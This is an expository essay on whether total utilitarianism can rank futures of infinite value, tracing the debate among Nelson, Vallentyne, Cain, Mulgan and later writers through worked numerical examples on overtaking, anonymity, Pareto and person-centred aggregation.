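# Can utilitarianism rank futures of infinite value? The debate between Nelson, Vallentyne, Cain and Mulgan, 1991–2002

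## Nelson's argument that utilitarianism needs happiness and suffering to end

Utilitarianism is the ethical theory that an act's rightness depends on the happiness and suffering it produces. Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill gave the theory its classic form in the late eighteenth and the nineteenth centuries. Quinton (1973), in *Utilitarian Ethics*, divides that form into two principles. The first is that an act's results determine whether it is right. The second is that only pleasure is good in itself and only pain is bad in itself. Utilitarians add up the good and bad in lives, which they call utility. Here utility means happiness minus suffering, measured in units, so a year with five units of happiness and two of suffering has a utility of three.

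Between 1991 and 2002 a handful of philosophers argued about what becomes of the theory if the adding never stops. Mark Nelson (1991), in *Utilitarian Eschatology*, raised the difficulty. Peter Vallentyne answered with a proposal to compare running totals, James Cain objected to the proposal, and Tim Mulgan concluded in 2002 that utilitarians should bypass the dispute. (Eschatology is the part of theology that deals with the end of the world. Nelson's title is only half a joke.)

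Total utilitarianism, the theory at issue, holds that an act is right if and only if no alternative would produce a greater total of utility. Quinton points out that a rule against lowering the general happiness would be useless when every available act lowers it. So most utilitarians since G. E. Moore compare an act with the agent's alternatives. If one act would yield 12 units of utility and the only alternative 9, the first is right and the second wrong because the first total is greater.

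### Two infinite sums

Suppose that time has no end, and that one act would produce one unit of utility every year forever, while another would produce two. After any finite number of years, the second act would have produced twice as much utility as the first. But total utilitarianism compares the sums over all time, and both are infinite, because each eventually exceeds any finite number. The second act therefore does not have the greater total.

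Almost everybody still thinks it is the better act. In *Infinite Ethics*, Bostrom (2011) imagines the numbers as days in the life of one immortal person, and most people would prefer the life with two units a day. Vallentyne introduces the puzzle with the same pair of futures in his encyclopedia entry *Infinity in ethics* (2001).

The two futures contain equally many units, even though the second adds two a year and the first only one. Georg Cantor showed in the nineteenth century that some infinite collections are bigger than others. There are more points on a line, for example, than whole numbers. But two collections are the same size if their members can be paired off with none left over, and the units of these two futures can be. If we number the units of the first future 1, 2, 3, …, one a year, and those of the second 1 and 2 in year 1, 3 and 4 in year 2, and so on, each future uses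 every positive whole number exactly once. Each unit in one future can then be paired with the unit of the same number in the other.

Landesman (1995), reviewing one of Vallentyne's papers, gives a good example that weakens the opposing intuition. Two people read numbered books for ever. One reads two a day but only the odd-numbered ones, and the other reads one a day, in order, without skipping any. Neither reads more books in total than the other, and the slow reader also reads the even-numbered books, which the fast one never opens.

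### From a wrong act to the end of pleasure and pain

Nelson turned this piece of arithmetic into an argument about what utilitarians must believe. Traditional utilitarianism, he claimed, implies when applied that all experience of pleasure and pain must either end once and for all or infinitely dwindle. The word "applied" matters. Garcia and Nelson (1994), in *The Problem of Endless Joy*, explain that one applies a moral theory by joining its account of obligation to a judgement that some particular act is permissible, or that some act is impermissible. Laid out in steps, the reasoning comes to this:

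1. An act is right if and only if no alternative would produce a greater total of utility.
2. Some act is wrong.
3. If pleasure and pain neither end nor dwindle, each of an agent's alternatives produces an infinite total, and none of these totals is greater than another.
4. So if pleasure and pain neither end nor dwindle, no act is wrong.
5. So pleasure and pain will end or dwindle.

Steps 1 and 2 are moral claims, and step 3 is meant to apply mathematics to a supposition. Step 5 is a prediction about the future of the universe. A utilitarian can apparently infer from the claim that a certain murder was wrong, without any evidence from astronomy, that sentient life will die out or fade away.

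A utilitarian who refuses to predict that happiness and suffering will end faces one of three unwelcome results. Suppose the future holds endless happiness and endless suffering, so that its total value is infinity minus infinity, which is undefined. Bostrom shows why by grouping an endless supply of +1s and −1s in two ways: (1 + 1 − 1) + (1 + 1 − 1) + … rises without limit, and (1 − 1 − 1) + (1 − 1 − 1) + … falls without limit. If an act is right when no alternative has a greater total, every act is right, because no alternative has a total. If an act is right only when its total is at least as great as each alternative's, no act is right, for the same reason. These two rules agree when totals are finite. A utilitarian who declines to apply either rule when there are no totals to compare has no verdict to give. The difference between the rules also explains the "or" in Garcia and Nelson's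 definition. Under the first rule, a utilitarian who judges that some act is wrong must accept the prediction, and under the second, so must one who judges that some act is permissible.

Garcia and Nelson concede in a footnote, crediting the philosopher Jordan Howard Sobel, that step 3 has exceptions. If one alternative leads to pleasure on balance at every moment for ever and the only other leads to pain on balance for ever, the first is plainly better by any utilitarian count. The same is true of a choice between endless pleasure and the end of all experience on 31 December. But hardly anyone faces choices like these, and a theory that could condemn acts only in such cases would be of little use.

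Sobel also suggested rejecting step 3 using non-standard analysis, a branch of mathematics with infinite numbers of many sizes, in which doubling an infinite number makes it larger. Garcia and Nelson thought the idea might deserve attention but did not claim to understand its details. Frances Howard-Snyder and Alastair Norcross would instead drop step 1, because they take utilitarianism and its relatives to be theories of what is good, not of what is right. Dropping it removes the word "wrong" from the argument but does not help anyone decide which of two endless futures is better.

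### Who should mind the prediction

Nelson claimed only that a theory with this consequence should be unacceptable to anyone who holds at least one of three theses.

One is that evaluative propositions cannot imply descriptive ones. This reverses David Hume's more famous claim that no "ought" follows from an "is", and the two are connected. If a moral claim implies that pleasure and pain will end or dwindle, then the fact that they will go on for ever would refute it, which a follower of Hume should find hard to accept. But the thesis is very strong as a general rule. "You ought to pull the child out of the pond" seems to imply that you are able to, which is a fact about you.

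Nelson's next thesis is that evaluative propositions cannot imply contingent facts about the future, meaning facts that could turn out otherwise. This thesis is narrower and more plausible than the previous one, because one can accept that duties imply abilities and still find it absurd that the wrongness of a theft should settle a question in cosmology.

The remaining thesis, that there will always be beings who experience pleasure or pain, has nothing to do with the logic of moral language. Many religious believers hold it, and so might someone who expects each generation to have a successor. Strictly, it conflicts only with the prediction that experience will end, since beings could exist for ever while their joys and pains faded, though few people who hope for eternal life hope for that.

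A utilitarian who rejects all three can accept the prediction and remain a utilitarian. Bennett (1993), in *The Necessity of Moral Judgments*, describes such a position. Most moral beliefs that depend on facts have a more general belief behind them. Someone who approves of capital punishment because it deters murder can learn that it does not, give up the approval, and keep the general principle about saving lives. But consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, would have no wider principle to fall back on if they stopped believing that the morally relevant future is finite, because their whole outlook presupposes it. On this view, the utilitarian assumes a finite future from the start and does not have to infer it from the wrongness of a murder. The assumption still needs support. Garcia and Nelson consider adapting Bennett's idea to defend utilitarianism, but they say the defence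 would rest on the controversial suppositions that human beings do not survive death eternally and that the species will become extinct.

### How fast must they dwindle?

If utility dwindles fast enough, its total can be finite even though experience never ends. Suppose an act leads to half a unit of utility in the first year, a quarter in the second, an eighth in the third, and so on forever. After *n* years the running total is 1 − 1/2ⁿ. This never passes 1 but gets as close to it as you like, so the whole sum is 1. An act that led to twice as much utility each year would have a total of 2, so a utilitarian could prefer it in the ordinary way.

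If the yearly amounts are instead 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, they also shrink towards zero, but their sum is infinite. This is because 1/3 + 1/4 is more than 1/2, the next four terms together are more than 1/2, the next eight are too, and so on without end. The running total grows extremely slowly and takes 12,367 years to pass 10. An act that doubled every yearly amount would have the same infinite total. Garcia and Nelson describe the second option as pleasure and pain asymptotically approaching zero, but this condition is too weak, because they must approach zero fast enough for the sum to be finite.

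Happiness and suffering must also each have a finite total separately. Suppose the happiness comes in amounts of 1, 1/3, 1/5, … and the suffering in amounts of 1/2, 1/4, 1/6, …. Counted alternately, 1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + …, they sum to about 0.69. Counted with two amounts of happiness for each amount of suffering, 1 + 1/3 − 1/2 + 1/5 + 1/7 − 1/4 + …, the same amounts sum to about 1.04. Total utilitarianism needs a total that doesn't depend on the order of counting.

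### The child born this year or next

A utilitarian could reply that people should look at the difference between the futures their acts lead to. Most acts seem to affect only part of the future. If I give a thirsty man some water, this year contains one more unit of value than it would have, and every later year is the same. Both totals may be infinite, but the difference between them is 1.

Garcia and Nelson challenge the reply with the ordinary decision of whether to have a child this year or next. The child born this year would be a different person from the child born next year, with different preferences, actions and descendants. If every generation has a successor, the two family histories may differ forever. Subtracting one future from the other then leaves the utilitarian with another infinite sum, perhaps +3 in one year, −5 in the next, then +2, with no year after which the difference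 stays at zero.

The reply is stronger where the effects really are finite. Tarsney and Wilkinson (2023), in *Longtermism in an Infinite World*, argue that on many ways of extending total utilitarianism to infinite cases, people who can affect only a finite part of the universe may reason as if only that part existed. Without such an extension, even the glass of water is a problem for the version of utilitarianism that Garcia and Nelson note some philosophers hold, which requires agents to bring about the best possible world, because adding one unit to an infinite total leaves the total unchanged. A utilitarian can insist that only the effects of the act count, but Bostrom observes that this would mean people ought to do good even when it doesn't make the world better, which is an odd position for a utilitarian.

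### Who saw it earlier

The problem first arose in economics. In 1928 Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher and mathematician, asked how much a nation should save, and refused to give later enjoyment less weight than earlier enjoyment. Total enjoyment over an endless future could then be infinite. He avoided this difficulty by assuming a highest attainable level of enjoyment, which he called Bliss, and looking for the plan with the smallest total shortfall from it, which can be finite. The philosopher Krister Segerberg published "A Neglected Family of Aggregation Problems in Ethics" in 1976, and Bostrom cites it alongside Nelson's paper.

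The claim for Quinton is more doubtful. He wrote in 1973 that an action's consequences "extend indefinitely" into the future, so that evaluating all of them is logically impossible. Bennett presents Nelson's paper as developing this point at length. Landesman objects that "indefinite" is not "infinite", and that Quinton thought the difficulty vanished if rightness depended on the results one could rationally predict, since a finite body of knowledge supports only limited predictions. Landesman seems to be right. Quinton's worry is that nobody could finish evaluating the consequences, and that would be equally true if their values formed the series 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …, which never stops but has a total of 1. Quinton's answer would not help against Nelson either, because "two units every year for ever" is a short prediction that a finite mind could have grounds for.

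### Bostrom's wider version

Nelson's problem requires an endless future, while Bostrom's requires only a universe with infinitely many people in it, wherever they are. Bostrom calls a world canonically infinite if, for some fixed amount of value, infinitely many things in it (such as lives or experiences) are at least that good and infinitely many are at least that bad. Fixing the amount rules out worlds where the values shrink so fast that they add up to a finite total. Anything we do changes a canonically infinite world by only a finite amount, which leaves an infinite quantity of good or bad unchanged. So it would make no moral difference whether we ended world hunger or caused a famine. Bostrom calls this result infinitarian paralysis.

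The world may well be of this kind. Bostrom argues that if space is infinite, as the cosmological evidence he cites suggests it probably is, it contains infinitely many planets and, with probability one, infinitely many people, happy and unhappy. Doubting the cosmology does not help the utilitarian much. An agent who is unsure about the facts is supposed to weigh each possible outcome by its probability, and even a one-in-a-thousand chance of an infinite amount of good or bad makes the expected amount infinite. As long as any such chance remains, the expected amounts are the same for every act, so Bennett's utilitarian, who only assumes that the future is finite, would have to be certain of it.

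Changing what counts as valuable does not help either, because beauty, virtue and satisfied preferences would also occur infinitely often. Average utilitarianism has the same problem as total utilitarianism. Bostrom concludes that any solution must change the rule for adding up value, the range of things included in the sum, or the rule for choosing an act. Vallentyne's proposal to compare running totals changes the first of these.

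## Vallentyne's proposal to compare running totals

Vallentyne recalls in *Answers to Five Questions on Normative Ethics* (2007) that he first took up the problem in 1991 as the commentator on a paper by Nelson. He published his solution in *Utilitarianism and Infinite Utility* (1993). He assumed that each act produces a finite amount of utility at each time, so that at any point in an endless future the amount produced so far is finite. He then compared these amounts instead of the infinite totals.

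An act's running total at a given time is all the utility it has produced up to then. Under Vallentyne's definition, which he labelled PMU*, one act produces more utility than another if and only if there is some time after which its running total is always greater. He combined this with a principle he called U, under which an act is permissible if and only if no alternative produces more utility.

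In his own example, one act produces 1, 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, … and the other 3, 3, 3, 3, 1, 1, 1, …. Their running totals are:

| Time | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | … | 11 | 12 | 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First act | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | … | 18 | 20 | 22 |
| Second act | 3 | 6 | 9 | 12 | 13 | … | 19 | 20 | 21 |

After four periods, the second act is ahead by 12 to 4. The first then gains one unit on the second each period, catches up at 20 in the twelfth, and stays ahead from then on. So the first act produces more utility, and if these are the only options, the second is wrong.

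The size of the early lead makes no difference. If the second act produced a million units in each of its first four periods, the first act would draw level at time 4,000,000 and would still be right. The economist Kenneth Arrow thought results like this were a reason against treating all generations alike. Lauwers (2014), in *The axiomatic approach to the ranking of infinite streams*, describes Arrow's example, in which an investment by the first generation yields benefits for ever. The endless gain outweighs any finite loss, so the best plan comes close to sacrificing the first generation. A utilitarian could reply that a very long finite future has the same implication.

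PMU* gives the answers most people want in the simple cases. A future with two units a year has a higher running total from the start than a future with one. Giving the thirsty man his water puts the running total one unit ahead this year, and it stays one unit ahead for ever. Nelson's argument relied on the claim that none of the infinite totals is greater than another. A utilitarian who adopts PMU* can accept that claim and still call some acts wrong, because U no longer refers to totals over all time.

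### More utility, or only a lasting lead?

Vallentyne thought that utilitarians need both principles, and no others, to keep the "coherence and spirit" of their theory when utilities are infinite. Cain (1995) quotes this claim in *Infinite Utility* to dispute it. Part of Vallentyne's case was that almost anyone inclined to defend traditional utilitarianism would, on reflection, want two units of utility at every time to count as better than one. He could also point out that nothing changes in ordinary finite cases, because once both acts have stopped having effects, their running totals are their final totals.

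Landesman found the idea attractive and compared it to an endless race between Achilles and the tortoise around a track. If Achilles takes the lead and we know he will never lose it, we can call him the winner even though the race never ends. But Landesman saw no reason to insist that the leading act produces *more* utility. He thought Vallentyne could have defined a relation such as "always keeping ahead" and advised utilitarians to care about that.

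This dispute is partly about a word, though Vallentyne tried to defend it. In a footnote to *Infinite Utility and Temporal Neutrality* (1994), he imagined two people reading numbered books. One reads the next two unread books each day and the other reads only the next even-numbered one, so the faster reader reads everything the slower one does and more. Landesman answered this footnote with his own example of two readers, described earlier. The comparison depends on which books each reader picks, so PMU* has to rest on the judgement that utilitarians should want a lasting lead.

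### When the lead keeps changing hands

Suppose one act produces utilities of 1, 0, 2, 0, 2, 0, … and another produces 0, 2, 0, 2, 0, 2, …. The running totals are 1, 1, 3, 3, 5, 5, … and 0, 2, 2, 4, 4, 6, …. The first act is one unit ahead at every odd time, and the second is one unit ahead at every even time. Neither act stays ahead, so neither produces more utility than the other, and U permits both.

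The fact that PMU* does not rank the two acts does not mean they are equally good. Adding half a unit to the first act at the start makes it better, but its running total is still lower than the second act's at every even time, so PMU* still does not rank them. If the original acts had been equally good, the extra half unit should have broken the tie.

Changes of lead could be very common. In Garcia and Nelson's example of the child born this year or next, the two family histories differ for ever. If a fair coin toss decided whether each year's difference was +1 or −1, then with probability one the lead would change infinitely often. U would permit either choice, and much of Nelson's worry would return. Landesman's wording suggests a solution, because he refers to acts whose *expected* consequences eventually stay ahead. The expected effect of each coin toss is zero. So if giving someone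 water does one unit of good now and also starts an endless series of such tosses, its expected running total stays one unit ahead.

### When every option has a better alternative

Landesman's main objection is that U can leave an agent with no permissible option. If she can pick any whole number and bring about that many units of utility every year for ever, then whatever number she picks, the next one would have produced more. Every option therefore has a better alternative, so U rules them all out.

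The problem can also arise with finite totals. Landesman imagines someone who offers to buy your used car for any sum you name from $1 up to, but not including, $1,000. If cents can be split, there is no best price to ask, because you could always ask for slightly more, such as $999.999 instead of $999.99. He grants that Vallentyne did not set out to solve this larger problem, but thinks a good solution to one problem should also solve the other.

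Requiring a moral theory always to permit some option seems too demanding. Ordinary total utilitarianism also forbids every option when there is no greatest total, so the objection gives nobody a reason to prefer it to Vallentyne's theory, U. In work on moral dilemmas, Vallentyne has also argued that a situation in which every option is wrong is not a contradiction, and that whether such situations exist is a question for moral theory. He therefore need not regard U's verdict as incoherent, though an agent who wants advice will find it useless.

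Vallentyne's encyclopedia entry *Infinity in ethics* describes a harder version. At time 1 an agent can produce one unit of value or wait. At time 2 she can produce two units or wait, and so on, but she can produce only once. Waiting always makes a larger amount available, so an agent who optimises at each step waits forever and produces nothing. Requiring only a satisfactory result does not help if we judge each step separately, because an agent who waits can still get a satisfactory result later. Vallentyne suggests judging whole strategies instead, such as "produce at time 5" or "never produce". This rules out "never produce" and allows any strategy that yields a satisfactory amount. U would still forbid every strategy, because producing at time 6 is better than producing at time 5, and so on.

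### The same utilities in a different order

In *Should Utilitarians Be Cautious About an Infinite Future?* (1995), Luc Van Liedekerke objected that PMU* violates an impartiality condition central to utilitarianism. Henry Sidgwick, whom Lauwers quotes, held that the time at which people live cannot affect the value of their happiness. The condition known as anonymity expresses this idea by requiring that rearranging a future's utilities among times makes it neither better nor worse.

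*Infinity in ethics* gives a simple pair of futures that shows the trouble:

- First: 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, …
- Second: 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, …

The first future's running totals are 1, 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, … and the second's are 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, …. From time 2 on, the first total is always one unit higher, so by PMU* the first future has more utility. But the first future is only a rearrangement of the second. The second becomes the first if the 1 at time 1 stays where it is, the 1 at time 3 moves to time 2, every later 1 moves two places earlier, and every 0 moves two places later. No value moves more than two places.

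Giving up PMU* would not remove the conflict. Under the strong Pareto principle, one future is better than another if it has at least as much value at every time and more at some time. The first future above has more value at time 2 and the same at every other time, so it is better by strong Pareto. But the two are equally good by anonymity, so a theory that accepts both principles without restriction is inconsistent.

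Retreating to the weaker Pareto principle, which applies only when one future has more value at *every* time, does not help either. The stream 0, 1, −1, 2, −2, … contains each integer exactly once. Adding one unit at every time gives 1, 2, 0, 3, −1, …, which is better at every time but still contains each integer exactly once, so it is a rearrangement of the original.

Vallentyne had already accepted the incompatibility in his 1994 paper, where he took the statement of it and an example from Van Liedekerke's then-unpublished work. In a reply he wrote in 1995, *Infinite Utility: Anonymity and Person-Centredness*, he conceded that Van Liedekerke was right about an important point, but denied that this made the idea behind PMU* less plausible than the standard comparison of totals. The standard comparison respects anonymity but has a serious drawback, since it does not count an extra unit of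 happiness in every year for ever as an improvement.

Lauwers and Vallentyne (2004), in *Infinite Utilitarianism*, give a more positive argument for siding with Pareto. They propose that the ranking of two worlds should depend only on the differences between them at each location. Subtracting the second future above from the first, time by time, gives 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, …, which sums to 1. An empty future sums to 0, so the difference is better than nothing. Adding the second future back to both sides should preserve this ranking, which makes the first future better than the second. Utilitarians always reason this way in finite cases. A defender of unrestricted anonymity has to say that this reasoning fails in infinite cases, which Lauwers and Vallentyne admit is a consistent position.

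This argument does not support everything that PMU* implies. The running total of the stream 1, 1, −1, 1, 1, −1, … climbs without limit, and that of −1, −1, 1, −1, −1, 1, … falls without limit. Lauwers and Vallentyne point out that both streams contain the same values, infinitely many +1s and infinitely many −1s, in a different order. PMU* ranks the first above an empty future and the second below it. Pareto does not settle either comparison, because each stream is better than an empty future at some times and worse at others. The two rankings therefore depend on the order of the values, and a defender of PMU* needs some reason to think that the order matters. Times do at least have a natural order, unlike people.

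### Ng's reply

The economist Yew-Kwang Ng proposed restricting anonymity. In *Infinite utility and Van Liedekerke's impossibility*, Ng (1995) distinguishes a weak form of time-neutrality, which covers only finitely many interchanges of utility, from a strong form that also covers infinitely many. Utilitarians need only the weak form. PMU* satisfies it, because finitely many interchanges leave the running totals unchanged after the last time they affect.

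Van Liedekerke's side can reply that if swapping two values makes no difference, repeating such swaps any number of times should make none either. Ng responds that infinitely many changes of zero need not add up to zero, because their combined effect is mathematically indeterminate.

We can see this with the pair above. If we start from 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, … and swap the values at times 2 and 3, we get 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, …, which matches the better future except that a 1 is missing at time 3. Swapping times 3 and 5 moves the gap to time 5, and swapping times 5 and 7 moves it to time 7. After any finite number of swaps a gap remains, and from that time on the running total is one unit short of the better future's. The gap disappears only when the infinite series of swaps is complete. The unit that fills it does not come from any particular time, since each swap only moves the gap later.

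This makes Ng's restriction look less like a device for saving PMU*. Still, it may permit too few rearrangements. Finitely many swaps cannot turn 1, 0, 1, 0, … into 0, 1, 0, 1, …, although the streams differ only in the order of the two values within each successive pair. In *Infinite utility* (1997), Lauwers argued that finite anonymity is not the right requirement for endless streams and proposed a stronger one, fixed step anonymity. It allows infinitely many moves provided that they stay within successive blocks of one fixed length. By this standard the two alternating streams are equally good. The standard does not make Van Liedekerke's two streams equally good, because moves within blocks would leave the running totals equal at the end of each block, and in his pair they are never equal after time 1.

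Ng also thought the problem was harmless in practice, because the universe and its sentient beings will end and expected utilities are therefore finite. Bostrom's argument about small probabilities is a good reason to doubt this part of Ng's reply.

### What economists already had

Economists had been comparing running totals for almost thirty years. In 1965 Hiroshi Atsumi and Carl Christian von Weizsäcker, who were studying how much a growing economy should invest, developed criteria for endless streams of utility. One of these, the overtaking criterion, is the same as PMU*. Vallentyne arrived at it independently, and in 1994 he thanked the philosopher John Broome for telling him about this literature.

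The related catching-up criterion counts one stream as at least as good as another if any shortfall in its running total, compared with the other's, shrinks to zero in the long run. The two criteria rank 1, 0, 0, 0, … and 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, … differently. Both streams have a total of 1, but the running total of the second never reaches 1, so the first is always ahead. PMU* therefore counts the first as producing more utility, which contradicts ordinary total utilitarianism in a case where both totals are finite. The catching-up criterion ranks them equal because the lead shrinks to zero. The catching-up criterion does less well with 1, 0, 1, 0, … and 0, 1, 0, 1, …, where it ranks the first stream higher only because each unit arrives one period sooner. PMU* does not rank this pair, since the running totals are equal after every even-numbered period.

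Lauwers and the economist William Zame showed around 2010 that no ranking anyone can explicitly construct compares every pair of streams while satisfying both strong Pareto and finite anonymity. Complete rankings that satisfy both can be shown to exist only by using the axiom of choice, a principle of set theory that guarantees that certain selections exist without giving a rule for making them. So a utilitarian who wants a usable criterion that satisfies both principles has to accept that it will leave some pairs unranked.

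### Ord's infinite totals

Ord (2025), in *Evaluating the Infinite*, not only ranks futures but gives them infinite values of different sizes. He uses the hyperreal numbers, which come from the non-standard analysis that Sobel had recommended to Garcia and Nelson. An endless sequence of ordinary numbers represents each hyperreal, and Ord lets a future's running totals represent its value. A future with one unit at every time has the running totals 1, 2, 3, …, and he calls this infinite number ω (omega). Two units at every time give 2, 4, 6, …, which is 2ω. If the one-unit future loses its first unit, its value falls to ω − 1. Ord suggested the approach to Bostrom in 2004, and Marcus Pivato explored it rigorously in a 2008 working paper.

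On this view, Nelson's premise that no infinite total is greater than another is false, and a utilitarian can go back to comparing totals. One hyperreal is greater than another when its sequence is greater at a "large" set of places. Any set that leaves out only finitely many places is large. For every division of the places into two infinite sets, such as the odd and the even places, we have to decide which set counts as large, and these decisions must be consistent with one another. A complete set of decisions is called an ultrafilter, and there are many of them.

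If one future's running total stays ahead from some time on, that future has the greater value whichever ultrafilter we use. When the lead alternates, as with 1, 0, 2, 0, 2, 0, … and 0, 2, 0, 2, …, the first future is worth one unit more if the ultrafilter counts the odd places as large, and one unit less if it counts the even places as large. Ord treats a comparison as settled only when every ultrafilter agrees. This gives the same ranking as the overtaking criterion, and he says that someone who only wants a ranking might as well use that simpler rule. The numerical values are useful for other purposes, such as evaluating gambles. An even chance of 2ω or nothing has an expected value of ω, the same as one unit at every time for certain.

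Unrestricted anonymity still fails. Finite rearrangements leave a future's value unchanged, but infinite ones can alter it. For example, 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, … is a rearrangement of 1, 0, 1, 0, … but is worth exactly one unit more. Ord accepts this in order to keep Pareto, though his own example makes the problem look worse. Adding an empty period before 1, 2, 3, … gives 0, 1, 2, 3, …, which is worth ω units less. It is strange that a short delay should make a future infinitely worse. But taking one unit away from every period would produce the same stream, and any version of Pareto must count that as a loss. We cannot tell the delay from the loss by the numbers alone.

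The method also needs a first value, a second value and so on. Times supply this order, but Ord writes that he cannot see how to apply the method to an infinite set of persons, each with their own utility.

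## Cain's objection: adding up by time or by person

A time-centred approach compares futures by the utility at each time, as running totals do by adding up utility one time after another. A person-centred approach instead adds up the utility in each person's life and compares futures person by person. The philosopher John Broome introduced the word "locations" for whatever utility is attached to, such as people or moments of time.

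In finite cases, adding up value by time gives the same total as adding it up by person. Askell (2018), in *Pareto Principles in Infinite Ethics*, gives the example of five people born on the same day who each enjoy 10 units a year for 50 years. Counting by time gives 50 units a year for 50 years, and counting by person gives 500 units for each of five people, so both total 2,500. Cain's objection to PMU* is that in infinite cases the two methods can favour opposite acts.

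### The sphere of suffering

Cain imagines a universe with infinitely many immortal people, but only finitely many in any finite volume. They never move, and no one else will ever be born. An agent has to create a sphere that starts one foot across and widens by a foot every year. Under the first act, everyone inside the sphere suffers and everyone outside is happy. Under the second, everyone inside is happy and everyone outside suffers.

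At any moment the sphere contains only finitely many people. So under the first act there are always infinitely many happy people and only finitely many sufferers. Up to any date, the first act has therefore produced infinite net happiness, while the second has produced infinite net suffering. By PMU*, the first act is better.

But the sphere eventually reaches everyone. Under the first act, someone who lives 100 feet from the centre is happy for the 199 years it takes the sphere to reach her, and then suffers for ever. Under the second, she suffers for those 199 years and is then happy for ever. Other people's lives follow the same pattern, except that those inside the sphere from the start only suffer under the first act and are only happy under the second. So the second act is better for everyone. Cain adds that Bentham would have chosen it too, because Bentham worked out each person's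 balance of pleasure and pain before adding the balances together.

A defender of PMU* could reply that the case is unfair, because Vallentyne assumed that each act produces a finite amount of utility at each time, and here infinitely many people are alive at once.

### The headache

Cain's second example removes this feature. The world starts with one person, the population triples at the end of every month, and everyone lives for 80 years and one month. A month with a headache is worth −1 and a month without one is worth +1. Under one act, people have no headache for the first month of their lives and then have a headache for the remaining 960 months. Under the other, they have a headache for the first month and never again.

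The first of these acts gives every person a lifetime total of 1 − 960 = −959, and the second gives every person +959. But the first act produces these amounts in its first four months:

| Month | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People in their first month | 1 | 2 | 6 | 18 |
| Older people | 0 | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| Utility that month | +1 | +1 | +3 | +9 |
| Running total | 1 | 2 | 5 | 14 |

The other act produces the same amounts with the opposite sign. Because the population keeps tripling, there are always at least two people in their first month for every older person. The first act therefore stays ahead for ever, and PMU* favours it even though it gives everybody 80 years of pain.

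The result depends on endless growth. If births ended after the fourth month, the 27 people alive would live out their lives, the total would be 27 × −959 = −25,893, and the two methods would agree again. If growth never ends, most of the pain that the people already born will suffer is always ahead of them, and newcomers enjoying their one good month always outnumber those already in pain.

No real population could triple every month for ever, but similar conflicts arise without population growth. Jonsson (2021), in *Infinite utility: counterparts and ultimate locations*, describes a world he calls Ordeal, where one person is born each period and lives for two. The first person's life contains −2 and then +4, the second's −8 and then +16, the third's −32 and then +64, and so on. Every life is good on balance, yet every period's total is negative (−2, −4, −16, −64, …), because each newcomer's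 bad period outweighs the previous person's good one.

The stakes keep rising in Ordeal, but Askell gives an example where they stay the same. In it, the same endless list of people will be born from frozen embryos whatever we do. Under one policy, three people are born in each generation, with one unit of utility each. Under another, one person is born in each generation, with two units. Every generation has more utility under the first policy (three units instead of two), but every person has more under the second (two units instead of one).

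### Lifetimes first, running totals second

Cain was not inclined to accept utilitarianism himself, but he suggested that a utilitarian should count an act as better if it gives each individual concerned more utility than the alternative does. Often neither act gives every individual more utility, and he thought a utilitarian might properly use running totals to decide some of those cases.

Cain illustrates this by making the people around the sphere mortal. Everyone now lives for exactly 80 years, and infinitely many people are alive at every instant. Whichever act the agent chooses, infinitely many people have good lives and infinitely many have bad ones. Cain finds it appealing, "at least at first glance", to keep the suffering inside the sphere, so that happiness always exceeds suffering.

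This becomes less clear if we suppose that people in every village are replaced when they die. The sphere reaches each village after a finite time and never leaves it. If the suffering is inside the sphere, each village has a finite number of happy generations followed by an endless series of miserable ones. So if we compare the acts village by village, it is better to have the suffering outside. Running totals give the opposite answer only because they give times priority over places, and a utilitarian would need a reason for that priority.

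*Utilitarianism and the Moral Significance of an Individual (2005)* draws a conclusion less favorable to utilitarianism from two acts that both yield infinite utility. Neither yields more than the other, but one is clearly preferable. If so, the paper argues, an individual's moral importance cannot consist entirely in contributing to maximum utility. A utilitarian who puts lifetimes first could answer that each person still matters only through the utility in her life, but this utilitarian no longer holds that only the overall amount counts.

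### When the answer depends on how fast you are moving

Cain's third example concerns the idea of a running total "at a time". According to relativity, observers moving at different speeds can disagree about whether two distant events happen at the same time, and neither is mistaken. This disagreement can reverse a verdict of PMU*.

In one example, two planets are ten light years apart and at rest relative to each other. A good event worth +1 happens on the first planet every year forever. A bad event happens on the second planet every year, worth −½ the first time and −1 every time after that. For people on the planets, the first good event is simultaneous with the first bad one, the second good event with the second bad one, and so on. In the frame of reference of a traveller flying from the first planet towards the second at a tenth of the speed of light, the first bad event happens before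 all the other events. The first good event is then simultaneous with the second bad one, the second good event with the third bad one, and so on.

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the planets | 1 − ½ | 1 − 1 | 1 − 1 | 1 − 1 | always +½ |
| For the traveller | −½ | 1 − 1 | 1 − 1 | 1 − 1 | always −½ |

If the alternative is an act that prevents both series of events, so that its running total is always 0, PMU* makes it wrong for people on the planets and right for the traveller. Cain suggested that PMU* might apply only when every frame gives the same result. (His version has only the two series of events and two frames. This report adds the planets and the speed to make the example concrete.)

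Wilkinson later took up this problem in *Aggregation in an infinite, relativistic universe*. *Infinite invariant impartial consequentialism* outlines one solution, which adds up value in the order given by the spacetime interval, a measure of separation that is the same for all observers, however fast they move. To keep each subtotal finite, it treats value as spread over regions of spacetime instead of concentrated at points. The resulting ranking doesn't depend on the observer's speed, but it leaves some outcomes unranked.

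### What Vallentyne conceded

In his 1995 reply, Vallentyne conceded Cain's main point as well as Van Liedekerke's. Jonsson quotes him as saying that "the spirit of traditional utilitarianism goes with the person-centered approach". But, as with anonymity, Vallentyne denied that this favoured the standard comparison of totals.

Adding up whole lives gives the right answer in the headache case, because infinitely many lives at −959 add up to minus infinity and infinitely many at +959 add up to plus infinity. But if the same infinitely many people could all have a lifetime utility of one or all have a lifetime utility of two, both totals are plus infinity. This is Nelson's original problem with people in place of years. A utilitarian who agrees with Cain about lifetimes still needs a way to compare infinite collections of them.

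Vallentyne denied that, when populations differ, a world where everyone has two units is always better than a world where everyone has one. The one-unit world might contain everybody from the two-unit world plus a hundred clones of each. For every person with two units in the smaller population, the larger one has 101 people with one unit each. A total utilitarian could hardly think the smaller population was obviously better. Jonsson adds an example without clones, in which every generation has a billion people with two units each in one future, and ten people with 2.1 units each in the other.

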